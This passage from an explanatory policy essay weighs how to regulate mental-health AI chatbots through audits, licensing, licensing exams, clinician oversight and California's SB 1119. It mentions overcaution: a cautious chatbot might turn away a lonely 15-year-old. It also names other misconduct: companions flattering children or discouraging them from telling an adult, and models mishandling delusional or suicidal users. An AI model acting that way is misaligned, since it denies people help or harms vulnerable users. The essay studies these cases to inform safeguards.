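According to Citizen Portal's report of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors lack objective standards. Its witness warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed an earlier version of the bill. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put that version's cost to the state at an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year.

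The Chamber has a point about mental health. Financial auditors apply accounting rules their profession already shares, whereas the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely agreed on what makes a good AI reply. But clinicians using VERA-MH's rubric for suicide risk agreed much more, so auditors could start with that rubric.

### Licensing an AI as if it were a clinician

Some health policy researchers would combine all three standards in a license for the AI itself. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra propose licensing medical AI much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision. They argue that device rules suit narrow tools from a single manufacturer, but not general models that one company builds and another adapts. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania,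 describes the main stages:

1. The system passes examinations in defined skills.
2. It completes a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems.
3. It receives a license that lists what it may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.
4. Each clinic decides whether to use it and monitors the results.
5. The developer repeats the tests every year and reports clinical performance.
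6. A board investigates complaints and can require fixes, suspend the license or revoke it.

The depression chatbot's license might cover only behavioral activation for adults with mild to moderate symptoms. A supervising clinician and the clinic would be liable for the chatbot's riskier work, and the developer would be liable for what it did with more autonomy.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed licensing in an April 2026 article. Alon Bergman said in an interview with Penn LDI that a primary care AI system would have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing examinations, then treat a set number of patients under review. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue time-limited licenses that bind the states.

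The two proposals may differ on what receives the license. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* says that Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and let clinics decide how to use it. Bergman stresses that the risk lies in how a clinic deploys a model. Experience with Claude Fable 5 supports Bergman, because Anthropic's fix for the model's problems with suicidal users applied only in the company's own app.

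In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the flexibility of licensing but doubted that liability for errors was settled, and were unsure whether boards could acquire the necessary expertise. They also expected that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's dangers before release.

A board would find it harder to discipline a chatbot than a person. Suspending Martin would leave a few dozen clients needing another therapist, but if the board suspends a chatbot with a million users, all of them lose their helper on the same day, and some will be in crisis. The board might therefore hesitate to suspend a chatbot, so it would need milder powers, such as ordering the company to restore an earlier version.

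Supporters of licensing also disagree about how cautious it should be. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrows what an AI may do, to keep professions from shutting out competition. But this would make it harder to restrict a system after evidence of harm. Utah has already let a company's software renew some prescriptions on its own. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

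### What passing a licensing examination shows

Models already do well on the part of a license that is easiest to test. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (Zeng, 2025) tested 16 models on 2,252 multiple-choice questions modeled on the US National Counselor Examination. GPT-4o got 94% right, against a pass mark of about 70%. One question described a sociable, relaxed woman and asked how the psychologist Hans Eysenck would have classified her personality (the answer is extroverted and stable).

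The questions came from public practice material, not the live examination. Zeng had a language model reword them and experts check them, but the originals may have been in the tested models' training data. Four small models scored exactly 26.20%, and their precision, another measure in the study, was the square of that figure. A model that always chose the same answer position would produce both numbers, so these scores probably reflect a fault in the testing more than the models' knowledge.

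Results in medicine are similar. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* cites studies in which models scored 81% to 95% on the US medical licensing examinations. By comparison, Triad's *National Behavioral Health Licensure Pass Rates* reports that about a quarter of human candidates fail the main psychology examination on their first attempt.

These scores show that models can answer questions about what counselors learn from books. They are poor evidence of safety, because GPT-4o scored highest on Zeng's questions but mishandled delusional messages more than half the time in the tests by Moore and colleagues. Zeng calls passing necessary but not sufficient for competent counseling.

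The examinations may not identify safe human therapists either. Ben Caldwell, a longtime critic of the exams, writes in Psychotherapy Notes' *Licensing exams get a failing grade* that no data link therapists' scores to safe practice. Caldwell (2024) adds in *Clinical exams in mental health do not meet testing industry standards* that the exams do not appear to meet the testing profession's own standards. Even if scores did predict safety in people, they might not for models, because a person who passes has usually also spent years seeing clients under supervision, while a model can pass without having helped anyone.

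### Licensed oversight of a system that talks to users

Another way to combine the standards is to let the AI talk to people directly and make a licensed professional responsible for supervising it. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves the AI's work, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the system as a whole. It proposes three layers: clinicians help design the safeguards, software monitors conversations as they happen, and clinicians review a selection afterward and use what they learn to improve the safeguards and monitoring.

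This resembles Ruth's supervision, since her supervisor listens to recordings and takes her calls rather than sitting in the room with Dana. But Ruth can say that something about Dana worries her, while a chatbot needs a reliable way to recognize when it should call for help.

Approving every message may achieve too little to justify the work it takes. The psychologist who checked the AI's messages in the Swedish feedback trial never changed one, though those messages only concerned homework in a structured course. Therabot's staff had to step in repeatedly over suicidal thoughts. Oversight therefore seems most useful for the few conversations that become dangerous, provided the monitoring software finds them.

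Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 350,000 coaching conversations contained a harmful reply, and the software classified 95% of both harmful and harmless conversations correctly. It would flag about 18,000 conversations, which one clinician could read in under nine months, compared with 14 years for all 350,000. But it would miss about 18 of the 350 harmful ones, and a clinician who read another 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. So the company would also need a way for users and families to report harm.

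Clinicians may not want to answer for a system they cannot control. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs. They assigned more liability to organizations than to individuals when the AI acted without referring cases to them, and accepted more liability themselves when it communicated its uncertainty. Clinicians have an interest in limiting their own liability, but their view is reasonable. If a company names a psychologist as responsible for a chatbot but does not let them delay an update or take the product offline, the arrangement protects the company more than its users.

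### Behavioral minimums for all, proof for treatment

A tiered standard would require every system that people confide in to meet minimum rules of behavior, such as not giving a suicidal user information about suicide methods. A system that claims to treat a condition would also need evidence from a trial. In both tiers, named people would be accountable for the result.

California's SB 1119 comes close to this for children. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop companions from flattering children excessively, claiming to have emotions, or discouraging children from taking breaks or telling an adult about a health or safety concern. A companion may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Violations can cost up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent and $15,000 if intentional.

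The rule on treatment depends on what the chatbot does, so a company could not avoid it by advertising the product as a wellness coach. It is hard to decide when help becomes treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that any AI therapy agent that assesses a person's mental state, recommends coping strategies or intervenes in a crisis should count as a medical device. If regulators applied that test to general assistants, it would cover much of what Dana's assistant does at midnight. A narrower test could require a trial only when a system identifies a disorder and then guides the person through a course of treatment for it.

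Behavioral minimums can also block help. Under SB 1119, companies must prevent a companion chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. This is a sensible protection against dependence, but a cautious company might have its chatbot turn away a 15-year-old who has told nobody else about feeling lonely. To prevent this, the minimums should penalize chatbots for abandoning users as well as for flattering them.

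Regulators would also have to decide how high to set the minimums. The testing company mpathic, in a press release carried by WBOC, says leading models generally avoided harmful replies but were less consistent at meeting clinical expectations in a crisis. A rule against clear harm would therefore exclude few leading systems, while one requiring a clinician's skill might exclude many. The lower minimum is probably better for an assistant, as long as it covers long conversations and failures to ask about danger.

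SB 1119 is weakest at making a named person responsible for the chatbot's safety. A company officer must sign a statement that the audit summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but need not sign under penalty of perjury or vouch for the chatbot's safety. A stronger rule would require the company to name the person who decides whether to release each version, and require that person to record what the tests found and why they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

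Under this tiered standard, the depression chatbot could treat adults like those in its trial once it had also passed tests with suicidal and manic users. The general assistant could keep talking with Dana at midnight, but could not diagnose her depression and take her through a course of treatment without a trial. If regulators applied the same principle to people, Ruth could work under her supervisor, and Martin would have to start measuring whether his clients get better.
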